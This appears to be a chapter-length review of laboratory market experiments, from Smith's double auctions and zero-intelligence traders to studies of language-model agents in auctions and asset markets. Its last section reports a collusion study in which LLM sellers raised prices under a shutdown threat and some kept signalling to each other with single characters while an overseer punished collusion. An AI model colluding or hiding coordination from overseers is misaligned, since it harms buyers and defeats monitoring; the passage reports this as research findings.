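With human buyers, the order of the queue alone determined whether the market converged to the competitive equilibrium. Collins and colleagues conclude that the poor record of posted offers probably comes from the queue and not from the one-time posting of prices. They may be right, but their sellers had to pay for production in advance and all had the same cost, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap in the 1984 experiment a different queue would have closed. It would also be hard to line buyers up by value in a real shop, because the shopkeeper, unlike an experimenter who assigned the values, doesn't know them.

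A posted-offer market combines rules about who names prices, when they can change them and who shops first. Switching from a double auction to posted offers changes all of these together, so comparing the two doesn't show which rule caused a difference in results. The double auction also has several versions. Bergstrom reports that Smith and Williams tried several computerised ones and got the most stable prices and the highest efficiency from one that kept waiting offers in a queue and always displayed the best bid and the best ask.

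For some policy questions, people need to know the effect of the whole package. Hong and Plott's *Rate Filing Policies for Inland Water Transportation* examined a proposal to make barge operators file rate changes with the US Interstate Commerce Commission at least fifteen days before they took effect. The study tested the rule in laboratory markets with many of the industry's economic features. The filing rule raised prices, reduced trading volume and efficiency, and hurt small participants. Plott's *Laboratory Experiments in Economics* likewise reports that posted pricing raises prices and reduces efficiency.

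### Bargaining in pairs

Chamberlin's and Smith's experiments differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of bargaining in pairs. Attanasi, Centorrino and Moscati (2016), in *Over-the-counter markets vs. double auctions*, compared bargaining in pairs with a standard double auction, running both as electronic markets. Traders in the first market each searched for a partner and negotiated privately, while everyone in the auction could see the offers. The private negotiations were less efficient. Their average closing price was below the competitive price, and traders exchanged fewer units than in competitive equilibrium.

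The low quantity contrasts with Chamberlin's markets, most of which had too much trading. Where Bergstrom's proof about excess trading applies, a shortfall means that some buyers and sellers could still have gained by trading with each other when the market closed. Bargaining in pairs can therefore waste gains through missed deals as well as through matches between the wrong people.

Attanasi and colleagues attribute the loss to the lack of information in the private market. That is plausible, since a buyer who can't see other offers can't tell a good price from a bad one. But moving from a double auction to private negotiation also changes how traders find each other. A third market, in which traders negotiated in pairs but could see every offer, would show how much of the loss comes from the missing information alone.

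The efficiency gap also varies with the number of traders. Attanasi, Centorrino and Manzoni (2020), in *Zero-Intelligence vs. Human Agents*, found this by running both kinds of market with 10, 20, 40 and 80 traders, using 6,400 economics and management students. A gap measured with ten traders may therefore not hold for larger markets. They also ran simulated traders that bid at random.

### The effect depends on the rest of the experiment

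Ketcham and colleagues found the same kind of dependence when they compared posted offers with double auctions. The effect of the institution appeared to interact with other features of the design. In terms of the formula, τ changes with *e*, so an average over their two schedules need not describe either one. If posted offers lower efficiency by 10 percentage points with one schedule and 2 with another, the average of 6 points is a poor forecast for both.

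The eight-trader example shows why such differences are likely. A seller was tempted to post 84 because two buyers had values of 90 or more and no spare seller could profitably charge less than 85. A fifth seller with a cost of 71 could undercut that price, which would remove most of the temptation. Ketcham and colleagues therefore compared prices with several predictions where they could, including the competitive price and the Nash equilibrium, in which no seller can gain by changing a price while the others keep theirs.

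Experience is likely to matter because the two rules give sellers very different amounts of practice in the same number of periods. A seller in a double auction can try several prices in a few minutes and see which ones attract a buyer, while a seller who posts prices can try only one per period. Part of an early gap between the rules may therefore be a difference in learning. Comparing experienced traders under both rules gives some idea of how much of the gap learning explains.

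Even when the market rule stays the same, the shape of supply and demand affects how long a market takes to settle. In one of Smith's 1962 tests, the sellers stood to gain much more than the buyers. The average price began at $2.12, far below the equilibrium of $3.40, then rose to $2.91 in the second period and $3.34 by the sixth. A researcher who stopped after two periods would have concluded that the double auction performs badly with this supply and demand.

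How well another rule performed depended on the environment. In the procedure named after the economist Léon Walras, an auctioneer announces prices and nobody trades until supply equals demand. Bergstrom reports that Patrick Joyce found this worked very well when conditions stayed the same and each person could trade at most one unit. When Smith and co-authors then tried it with supply and demand that shifted between periods and traders who could exchange several units, it was consistently less efficient than the double auction. Prices were still close to the competitive prediction, but traders seemed to hold back units to influence the price, and too few trades took place.

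Changing only the rule also doesn't show how the rule produces its effect. Suppose sellers open with higher prices under one rule and the market converges more slowly. The high opening prices may have slowed convergence, or the rule may have caused each separately. Randomly assigning the rule can't distinguish between these explanations, because the opening prices weren't randomly assigned.

Al-Ubaydli, List and Price (2010), in *The Nature of Excess*, got around a similar problem by randomising a price as well. Just before trading, they told participants that a trade in a similar market had occurred at a price they had picked at random. They wanted to test two theories of what makes prices move. In Walras's theory, prices fall faster the more the number of units on offer exceeds the number buyers want. In Smith's, the pull on prices depends on excess rent, which is the profit everyone would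 make if all who wanted to trade at the current price could do so, minus the total profit in competitive equilibrium. In the eight-trader market, sellers offer one unit too many at both 80 and 84, so Walras's theory predicts the same pressure at both prices. Excess rent is 10 at 80 and 14 at 84, so Smith's theory predicts a stronger pull at 84.

Smith tested the two theories in 1965 using whatever prices the traders produced. When Al-Ubaydli and colleagues reanalysed those data with stricter controls, the support for excess rent mostly disappeared. In their own experiments, which used the randomly chosen starting price, they found support for it both in double auctions and in markets where people bargained in pairs. Prices can therefore adjust in a similar way under the two institutions even when their efficiency differs.

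## Random traders as a baseline

People trading in a double auction usually get close to competitive equilibrium within a few periods. An experiment with only human traders can't show how much of this depends on skill, because all of them have some. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) removed the skill by replacing the people with "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that bid at random.

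The experiment grew out of a university course. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that he doubted press reports blaming computerised trading for the 1987 stock-market crash, and started a class on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University to learn more. The students first traded by keyboard and then wrote programs to trade for them. They also wanted to compete against a program by their teacher, so Dan Gode and Sunder wrote one with a single line of code. Sellers asked a random price between their cost and $200, the highest price in the market, and buyers bid a random price between zero and their value, with every price in the range equally likely. The program had no memory and did not search for a good price.

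Six copies of the program bought and six sold, with the same values and costs the students had faced. Theory predicted a price between $82 and $86. The programs' prices fluctuated more than the students' but ended up close to that range, and allocative efficiency was about 99%, nearly the same as for the students. Gode and Sunder assumed a bug had caused this result and spent months looking for it. They found many bugs, but fixing them didn't change the result.

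### Constrained and unconstrained traders

The 1993 paper compares people with two kinds of random trader. The constrained kind is the one-line program, which never makes an offer that could lose it money. The unconstrained kind ignores its own value or cost and picks any price the market allows. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reprints the average efficiency of each group in five markets with different supply and demand:

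| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained random | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 48.8% | 86.0% |
| Constrained random | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| People | 99.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 90.2% |

In four of the five markets, people and constrained random traders achieved efficiencies within one percentage point of each other. In the fifth, people did worse by seven points. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction "derives largely from its structure, independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

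The unconstrained traders' results vary much more, which may be because their efficiency depends on the market's particular values and costs. Given enough time, traders who ignore their values and costs will all trade. In the eight-trader market from the first section, this yields 70.8% of the possible gains. In Smith's first market of 1962, the buyers' values and the sellers' costs were the same eleven amounts, so the gains and losses would cancel out and efficiency would be zero. An efficiency of 70% would therefore be a considerable achievement in Smith's market but not in the eight-trader market.

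### How many chances each trader gets

If the only traders are the buyer with a value of 100 and the seller with a cost of 30, the buyer bids a random price from 0 to 100 and the seller asks a random price from 30 to 100. They trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The chance that the bid reaches a given ask *a* is (100 − a)/100. The average ask is 65, so the overall chance of a trade is 0.35.

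If they fail, they can draw again. The chance that they have traded after *n* independent draws is

1 − 0.65ⁿ,

which is about 0.88 for five draws and 0.99 for ten. The traders are no cleverer on the tenth draw than on the first. A rule that gives them ten chances instead of one turns a trade that usually fails into one that almost always happens.

For a buyer with value *v*, a seller with cost *c* and a highest possible ask of M, where M is at least *v*, the chance of a trade in one draw is

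(v − c)² / [2v(M − c)].

The gain from trade, v − c, enters as a square, so random traders mostly miss the trades that matter least. With M at 100, the three efficient pairs in the eight-trader market look like this:

| Buyer's value and seller's cost | Gain | Chance in one draw | Chance in ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 30 | 70 | 35% | 99% |
| 90 and 45 | 45 | 20% | 90% |
| 70 and 65 | 5 | 0.5% | 5% |

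If each pair could trade only with each other, they would achieve on average 28% of the possible gains with one draw and 91% with ten. In a real double auction, any buyer can trade with any seller, but LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011) found in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* that the number of draws matters there too.

Gode and Sunder's markets cancelled all waiting offers after every trade, a rule they listed as a mere simplification. Everyone who had not yet traded could then draw a new price. When LiCalzi and colleagues simulated markets with 200 constrained random traders, average efficiency was 91.0% with this rule and 49.7% when each trader could submit only one price and had to leave it standing. Nearly all of the loss came from profitable trades that never happened. The cancellations had a small drawback, because wiping out good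 offers made it easier for traders who should have stayed out of the market to get a deal. Cancelling the offers after only 70% of trades, chosen at random, still kept average efficiency above 90%.

So much of a market's efficiency comes from its structure, as Gode and Sunder said, but the term "double auction" is too broad to identify the structure responsible. Two markets can both let buyers and sellers post public offers at any time and still differ in efficiency by 40 percentage points because of a line in the software that few readers would notice.

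### Is avoiding losses a rule or a behaviour?

Unconstrained and constrained traders differ only in whether they can make offers that would lose them money. Gode and Sunder called this constraint "market discipline" and compared it to a budget, which would make it part of the institution. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (Gjerstad and Shachat, 2021) argues that the constraint is part of the traders' behaviour.

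A market can reasonably stop buyers from bidding more money than they have. But this would stop them from bidding more than the good is worth to them only if every buyer arrived with no more money than that. The organisers don't know what the good is worth to each buyer and have no reason to care. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that to enforce such a limit, the organisers would have to question buyers about their values, search them for extra cash and confiscate it, and a buyer could still get round the rule by lying. The constrained programs instead have individual rationality, which means that they never propose a trade that would leave them worse off. The jump from 48.8% to 98.2% in the fourth market therefore comes from changing the traders while keeping the market rules the same, which is nearly the opposite of the original conclusion.

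Gjerstad and Shachat are right about ordinary markets. In a laboratory, however, the experimenter assigns every value and cost, so the software can reject any offer that would lose money. Avoiding losses is then a rule of that market, but the results carry over to a real market only if the traders there avoid losses on their own. Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004) allow for both readings in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, where they write that random traders have just enough rationality to stay within their limits "or are constrained by market rules to do so".

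### Prices that do not settle

Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices converge to equilibrium. Prices do drift towards it within a single period. Buyers with high values tend to bid more and sellers with low costs tend to ask less, so they trade early, and the traders who remain have values and costs close to the equilibrium price. When the next period begins, everyone is back in the market and prices start swinging again.

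Gjerstad and Shachat measured the standard deviation of prices within a period. The median was 8.53 for constrained random traders and 1.70 for people. The human figure excludes the first five periods of each session, so it describes people with some practice. The random traders have no memory, so practice can't help them. The median was 1.74 for a simple learning program that used past offers to estimate how likely the other side was to accept each price, then chose the price with the highest expected profit. Stable prices therefore seem to require a little learning.

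Even the average price that random traders produce can be wrong. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, argued that random traders are too simple to explain how markets reach equilibrium. For example, Smith ran a market in which he gave every seller a cost of $3.10, which was also the equilibrium price. A constrained random seller never asks less than $3.10, so no trade can happen below that price and the average has to be above it. Smith's paid participants traded at exactly $3.10.

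Cliff and Bruten proposed a slightly more capable program called ZIP, for "zero intelligence plus". It still starts from random prices, but raises its profit margin when other trades suggest it could get a better price and lowers that margin when competitors' offers fail. According to *Time Matters* (2021), markets of ZIP traders behave like human markets in all of Smith's original set-ups.

### What survives of the original result

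Not losing money is a far weaker requirement than maximising profit. A constrained buyer with a value of 100 is as likely to bid 99 as 50, and no one trying to make money would bid that way. Economists had usually derived efficient markets from traders who maximise profit, but Gode and Sunder showed that a double auction can be efficient without them. Gjerstad and Shachat's objection does not overturn that finding. The finding also means that high efficiency in a double auction is poor evidence of clever traders.

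Random traders also help isolate a rule's direct effect. When the traders are people, changing only the rule can't separate this effect from the changes the rule causes in their offers. A random program draws its prices in the same way under every rule, so any difference comes from the mechanics of the rule. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the purpose of the method as using traders without a strategy to identify the effect of the market mechanism and, by comparison, the effect of the traders' behaviour.

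Random traders can also explain results that equilibrium theory gets wrong. A price ceiling above the equilibrium price affects trading in laboratory markets, although the theory predicts no effect. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found that a model with random traders accounts for many of these discrepancies, though not all. The formula for a single pair helps show why. If sellers can ask up to 200, a buyer with a value of 100 and a seller with a cost of 30 trade in 14% of draws. A ceiling of 100, well above the equilibrium range of 65 to 70, raises this to 35%.

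A rule that works well with random traders may work badly with traders who learn. Niu, Cai and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Price Fluctuation in Continuous Double Auctions*, tried to reduce price fluctuations among constrained random traders. They set each price to an average over the last four matched pairs of offers and tightened the rule on which new offers the market would accept. Alpha, Smith's measure of how far prices are from equilibrium, fell from 15.6 to 6.0, while efficiency fell only from 95.7% to 93.8%. With learning traders similar to Gjerstad and Shachat's, the same changes raised alpha from 4.2 to 5.3 and cut efficiency from 99.2% to 83.5%.

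### Baselines for language models

A study of language models in a market should therefore run random traders and a simple learner such as ZIP under the same rules, and report how far the model improves on each. A group of models that reached 95% efficiency in the fourth of Gode and Sunder's markets would score 46 points above unconstrained random traders but 3 points below constrained ones. Where constrained traders reach 99%, skill can add at most one point of efficiency, so the spread of prices is more informative.

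The baseline traders also need the same values and costs, the same price limits and the same number of turns as the models. In Chupilkin's double auction, each agent gets one turn per period. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), 22 traders share up to 300 turns per round. Gode and Sunder's programs could bid many times in a 30-second period, so their 99% is not a fair standard for a market where each agent gets only one turn.

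A study should state whether the agent or the software prevents losses. In the double auction in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a bid above the buyer's value is invalid, while Struski and colleagues' software lets agents trade at a loss. If the software blocks losing offers, constrained random traders are the right comparison, and the study should also report how often the models attempted such offers. A model that made many of them would look safe in the test but lose money in a market that could not check offers against its values. If the software allows losing offers, running both constrained and unconstrained random traders shows how much of the efficiency comes from avoiding losses.

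Some studies of language models already include baselines. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), a language model bid in an auction for electricity between households. It traded more than random bidders throughout. It also traded more than a simple learning program, which mostly repeats what has worked and occasionally tries something else, but mainly in roughly the first 40 episodes, while the program was still learning. If the study had compared the model only with random bidders, its early lead would have looked like a lasting advantage.

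*BLAST* (2026), a study of agents that trade radio spectrum rights, compares language models with a program that follows a fixed rule of thumb. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the models reached 64.9% efficiency in one scenario and the program reached 55.4%. In another scenario, the program reached 75.0% and the models 71.0%. The models made 54 transactions in the first scenario and the program made 22, so counting only trades would have greatly overstated the models' advantage.

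A group can do worse because its members are cleverer. In 1990, thirty programs competed for prizes in a double-auction tournament at the Santa Fe Institute. Todd Kaplan's winning program waited while others negotiated, then took the deal once the bid and the ask were close. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, this strategy earned the most when there were many kinds of trader, but efficiency fell when copies of Kaplan's program became the majority, since few traders were left to make offers. An evaluation that places one language model among random traders measures how well it can exploit them. An experimenter who wants to know how a market of such models would perform has to fill the market with them.

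## The same market rules with language-model traders

Chupilkin filled the eight-trader market with copies of one language model at a time and ran it under five sets of trading rules. The values (100, 90, 70 and 50), costs (30, 45, 65 and 85) and payoff instructions stayed the same. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three companies have since released stronger models. Each model traded in ten independent markets under each set of rules, for a total of 200 markets, and each market ran for five periods. The prompts did not reveal the equilibrium price.

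In the call market, everyone submits a sealed price. The software pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and stops when a bid is below the ask. In the posted-offer market, sellers name prices, then all buyers choose a seller at the same time. The posted-bid market swaps these roles. In the continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time in random order, and each can accept the best standing offer, post an offer or pass. In bilateral bargaining, the software pairs buyers with sellers at random, each side names one price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

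| Rule | Efficiency | Trades per period (3 is efficient) | Average gain per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 2.55 | 42 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 2.42 | 35 |
| Posted offer | 66.5% | 1.52 | 53 |
| Posted bid | 66.2% | 1.41 | 56 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 1.91 | 35 |

Traders have the least to do in a call market, where they only state a price and the software decides who trades with whom. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) likewise found that formal matching rules gave better results than free negotiation. The double auction produced almost as many trades as the call market but was 17 points less efficient, so the wrong traders must often have made the trades. Both posted markets missed about half the efficient trades, but the trades that did happen were valuable.

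Part of the loss in bargaining comes from random pairing rather than from the models. Each buyer meets each seller a quarter of the time. Of the 16 possible pairs, 13 can trade profitably, and their gains add up to 405. If all of these pairs reached a deal whenever they met, the average total per period would be 405/4 = 101.25, or 84.4% of the maximum. Random pairing therefore explains about 16 of the 44 missing percentage points, and failed negotiations explain the other 28. The loss is not visible in prices, which were closer to the competitive range in bargaining than under any other rule.

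### Which model does best depends on the rule

The averages hide large differences between the models:

| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 98.2% | 92.3% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Continuous double auction | 89.1% | 80.4% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Posted offer | 74.8% | 68.2% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Posted bid | 85.8% | 68.0% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
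| Bilateral bargaining | 57.1% | 54.4% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash came first in the call market and in bargaining, and last by a wide margin in the double auction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last under every rule except the double auction, where it came second. The effect of changing the rule depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. Moving from the call market to the double auction, GPT-5 lost 9.1 points, GPT-5 mini lost 11.9 and Gemini lost 64.8, while Claude gained 17.6. The average is a loss of 17.1 points, which describes none of the four well. Without Gemini, the average loss is only 1.1 points, so a researcher who had left it out would have concluded that the two rules work about equally well.

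Some comparisons are more stable. The call market beat both posted markets and bargaining with all four models, and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini under all five rules. However, each combination of model and rule was tested in ten markets, so a gap as small as 57.1% to 54.4% could be due to chance.

Naming its own value or cost as its price could explain Gemini's good results in the call market and bargaining, but not its result in the double auction. In the call market, this habit gives 100% efficiency because the software then matches exactly the right traders. In bargaining, it makes every profitable pair trade, for an average efficiency of 84.4%, compared with Gemini's 81.0%. If every trader in the double auction accepted any profitable offer and otherwise posted its own value or cost, no profitable pair would be left at the end, because whichever of the two arrived later would have accepted the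 other's offer. Efficiency would then be at least 70.8%, the result when all eight traders trade, which is twice what Gemini achieved. Either Gemini behaved differently when it could see other traders' offers, or the software rejected many of its replies. Chupilkin kept the raw replies, which would show which happened.

### Why posted prices favoured the other side

With people, posted offers tend to raise prices at the buyers' expense. With language-model traders, buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them. At the first split, a buyer with a value of 100 and a seller with a cost of 30 would trade at about 41, far below the competitive range of 65 to 70. Whichever side posted prices did badly, so buyers did not have a general advantage. Smith's 1964 markets showed a weaker version of this pattern with people, but sellers in those markets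 could call out a new offer at any time.

Chupilkin suggests that the side posting prices makes its offers attractive so that someone will accept them. *Learning to Sell* (2026) gives this some support, finding that general-purpose models acting as sellers tend to settle early and close many deals, but earn less overall than they could. But in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, where every trader ran on a language model, sellers pushed prices further and further above equilibrium, and prices had still not stabilized when the experiment ended.

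The market rule may also be responsible, because it differs from the one in most human experiments, where buyers take turns and a latecomer can still go to a more expensive seller. In Chupilkin's market, buyers choose simultaneously, and one who loses a cheap unit to another buyer gets nothing that period. An expensive seller then gets a customer only if a buyer deliberately skips the cheaper sellers to avoid competing for their units, so sellers have less reason to post high prices, whether the traders are people or language models.

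Simultaneous choice can also distort the recorded prices. Suppose three sellers post prices of 45, 70 and 80, and all the buyers pick the cheapest. The market records one trade at 45, and the two higher prices don't affect the average trade price. Buyers appear to get most of the gains even though two of the three sellers asked for high prices.

These collisions also reduce efficiency. Suppose the three sellers with the lowest costs all post 67.5 and the three buyers with the highest values each pick one of them at random. A given seller attracts at least one buyer with probability 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27. If the software chooses at random between buyers who pick the same seller, the market realises 70.4% of the possible gains on average, even though every price is right. The models realised 66.5%, which is only slightly lower.

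The averages don't show which explanation matters most. Comparing the prices sellers posted with the prices buyers paid would show how much of the low average comes from buyers crowding around the cheapest seller. Having buyers choose one at a time would show how much comes from simultaneous choice and make the comparison with people fairer.

### Smith's first market with 22 language models

Struski and colleagues repeated Smith's first market of 1962, where the equilibrium is six trades at $2.00. They ran it ten times each with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken. (An earlier repetition by Jia and Yuan, with other models and a different order system, had found no convergence.) The table gives alpha (lower means closer to equilibrium), followed by efficiency:

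| Round | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People in Smith's session (alpha only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1, 47% | 27.6, 79% | 24.7, 83% | 11.8 |
| 2 | 22.1, 59% | 18.2, 86% | 20.6, 70% | 8.1 |
| 3 | 18.6, 56% | 12.6, 89% | 25.7, 66% | 5.2 |
| 4 | 18.8, 36% | 13.6, 89% | 20.9, 58% | 5.5 |
| 5 | 15.6, 67% | 11.7, 91% | 28.1, 72% | 3.5 |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three, clearly moved towards equilibrium. Its average price fell from $2.33 to $2.13, and its efficiency rose to 91%. Its prices in the fifth round were still about as far from equilibrium as those of Smith's traders in the first round. The human figures come from a single session, so the exact size of the gap means little, but prices also converged in many later double auctions with people.

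Alpha overstates how well GPT-5.4 did. In the fourth round, GPT-5.4 had a lower alpha than Gemini, but its efficiency was only 36%, compared with Gemini's 58%. Alpha reflects only the trades that take place, and GPT-5.4 averaged 2.2 trades in that round instead of six.

The main reason for the missing trades was that traders haggled in tiny steps, usually improving on the best bid or ask by just one cent. This preserves as much profit as possible for a trader whose offer succeeds, but it uses up turns. The software gave turns to randomly chosen traders, with at most 300 per round. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, closing the gap in one-cent steps takes 100 successful improvements. At that pace, a round has time for about three trades, even if no turn is wasted.

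The models differed in how soon they stopped haggling. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the other side's offer when the gap between bid and ask was about 50 cents on average, while GPT-5.4 nearly always waited until the gap was almost gone. GPT-5.4 mini's buyers accepted at a gap of about 25 cents, and nearly 40% of their improvements on the best bid were larger than 25 cents. Its sellers mostly waited, and over 90% of their improvements were one cent. Since the buyers' values and the sellers' costs mirror each other, this difference between buyers and sellers must come from the model or the wording of the prompts. The difference also fits with prices staying above $2.00, because the buyers made most of the large concessions.

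Although GPT-5.4 was stubborn in other respects, once one side had made the first offer of an experiment, the other side's first offers were almost always exactly at each trader's own value or cost, which left no profit. The rules allowed traders to open with a more profitable price and improve the offer later.

Surprisingly, the smaller model produced the better market, but Struski and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of size. The limit of 300 turns may also have hurt GPT-5.4 most. They accept that more turns might have produced more trades, but argue that a slow market is a worse one. That is reasonable where speed matters, but the agents' prompts mentioned a limit without saying what it was, so a trader could not know when to stop holding out. Rerunning the experiment with a stated limit, or requiring each new offer to improve on the last by at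 least five cents, would show how much of the loss comes from the rules. With a five-cent minimum, closing a one-dollar gap would take 20 steps instead of 100.

### Two markets called double auctions

In Chupilkin's double auction, GPT-5 did better than its mini version. In the one that Struski and colleagues ran, GPT-5.4 did much worse than its own. The model versions and the values and costs differed, which could explain the reversal, but so did the rules:

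| | Eight-trader double auction | Double auction with 22 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | One per trader in each period | Up to 300 in each round, shared at random |
| Changing an offer | Not until the next period | Possible whenever the trader gets another turn |
| Offers that would lose money | The software moves them to the trader's value or cost | The software lets them stand |

With 22 traders and 300 turns, each trader gets about 14 turns, and more once others have traded and left. A trader who starts with an ambitious price can lower its demands later, so patience seems to carry almost no risk until the turns run out. With one turn per period, the same opening price can leave the trader without a trade for the whole period. A model could therefore do well in one market and badly in the other without changing how it bargains.

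Clipping, which changes offers that could lose money, matters just as much. If a buyer with a value of 50 bids 80, Chupilkin's software changes the bid to 50. This prevents a loss, but it also turns a mistake into the bid that is best for efficiency. If a model's buyers always bid 1,000 and its sellers always asked for 0, clipping in the call market would change every bid to the buyer's true value and every ask to the seller's true cost, and efficiency would be 100%. Without clipping, all eight traders would trade and efficiency would be 70.8%.

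Nothing suggests that corrected offers explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's 100.0% efficiency in the call market, and the prompts told traders not to bid above value or ask below cost. But efficiency alone can't rule this out, while a count of the corrected offers would. The efficiency figures from the market with 22 traders include any losses from bids above value or asks below cost, which the prompts there also forbade. The 71.5% average in one study and the 91% peak in the other therefore don't measure the same ability.

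### Bubbles in asset markets

In the markets described so far, each trader has a fixed private value or cost. In an asset market, traders can resell shares, so a trader may pay more than a share is worth in the hope of reselling it for even more. People regularly produce price bubbles in such experiments, even when they can work out what a share is worth.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) kept the rules of one such market almost the same but replaced the human traders with language models. Each trader began with four shares and 100 units of cash. Cash earned 5% interest per period, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 30 periods, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The share was worth 14 throughout, because 5% interest on 14 is 0.7, the same as the average dividend. A call auction set the price in each period. For each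 of six models, the researchers ran three markets, each with 20 copies of that model, and compared them with 19 human markets.

Henning and colleagues measured mispricing by averaging the squared difference between the market price and 14. It was 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.79 for GPT-4o and 26.4 for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models, compared with 430 for the average human price. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.7, 0.9, 5 and 21. They concluded that language models trade more rationally than people and make poor substitutes for them in market experiments.

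*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), a later study with nearly the same design, weakens the first half of that conclusion. It tested 14 models and used 20 periods instead of 30. On average, prices rose above the share's value of 14 and then fell back, as in human bubbles. The squared error was 18.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27.6 for GPT-4o, roughly 35 times the earlier figures for models with the same names. This difference is even stranger because the new prompt stated that the share was always worth exactly 14. Chance may explain part of it, since a single bubble can dominate an average over three markets. The rest of the prompt may also have contributed, since bubbles grew when Ouyang and Sui told every trader to chase price trends and shrank when they told them to concentrate on the share's underlying value.

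Their results also varied between models, with an error of 0.001 for DeepSeek V3, 114 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.05 for the newer Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone who claims that language models do or do not create bubbles therefore needs to name the model and the prompt.

It also needs to name the other traders. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied a market in which six participants only forecast next period's price and the software sets the current price from their forecasts:

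price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

Here 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is what the asset is worth. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is 193, so a shared optimistic forecast turns out to be nearly correct. Human groups had produced bubbles in five of six such markets. Of 15 models, each tested in markets made up of its own copies, four produced a bubble every time, including OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. When the researchers turned off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning, its bubbles disappeared.

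Saxena and colleagues then ran 50 markets that each mixed six different models. About half had a bubble, although only two of the six models produced bubbles on their own. In another test, a single Gemini 3 Flash joined five copies of Qwen3-14B. It soon stopped forecasting 60 and began to predict what the others would do. It earned more than they did and made the price swings sharper. Anyone who had tested Gemini 3 Flash only with copies of itself would have expected it to steady the market.

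### When a high price is not collusion

Sellers collude when they coordinate to keep prices high. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in markets with five sellers, each with a cost of $80, and five buyers, each with a value of $100. Most of the sellers ran on GPT-4.1 and some on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each of 30 rounds, every trader could submit one price, and the software matched bids with asks at the end of the round. The market was therefore closer to a repeated call market than to the continuous double auction that the title suggests. In the basic version, sellers could also send each other messages.

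The study counted prices above $90 as higher than competitive, and treated one-cent price cuts in a quiet market as a possible signal of willingness to cooperate. Struski and colleagues object that both signs assume sellers who don't collude would reach the competitive price. Their own traders could not send messages, but they still moved in one-cent steps and often missed the equilibrium. The point is easier to see if the gap between the observed price and the equilibrium price has two parts:

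observed − equilibrium = (observed − non-colluding) + (non-colluding − equilibrium).

The "non-colluding" price is the one the same models would reach if they could not coordinate. Only the amount by which the observed price exceeds it can be collusion. GPT-5.4 mini's average price in the fifth round was $2.13, which is 13 cents above equilibrium, but if that model would reach $2.13 without coordinating, none of the 13 cents is due to collusion.

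These traders may have coordinated silently, since they could all see the history of offers. But GPT-5.4 also moved in one-cent steps, and its average price was at or below $2.00 in four of the five rounds, which is lower than a cartel of sellers would want. A competing seller would also undercut a rival by one cent, because that is the smallest price cut that could win the next customer.

Another problem with the collusion study's theoretical baseline of $90 is that it is only the midpoint of a range of competitive equilibria. At any price between $80 and $100, all five sellers want to sell and all five buyers want to buy, so every price in that range is a competitive equilibrium. The highest average price in the study, $96.26, is inside the range, so price alone can't show collusion in this market.

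Comparisons between versions of the market don't depend on that baseline. The average price was $90.52 when sellers could exchange messages and $87.71 when they couldn't, though the margins of error overlap. The sellers who could talk also earned less in total, $451 compared with $613, so their higher prices must have lost them trades. Pressure had a much clearer effect. When the company's chief executive sent a message threatening to shut down sellers with poor margins, the average price rose to $96.26. When an overseer read the sellers' messages and punished collusion, the price fell to $86.24, although some sellers kept trying to coordinate with single characters such as a downward arrow.

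The messages and the sellers' written plans are better evidence of collusion than the prices. The executive's threat may have raised prices simply by making each seller more stubborn, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. Repeating the version of the experiment that included the threat, with messages turned off, would help separate stubbornness from coordination.

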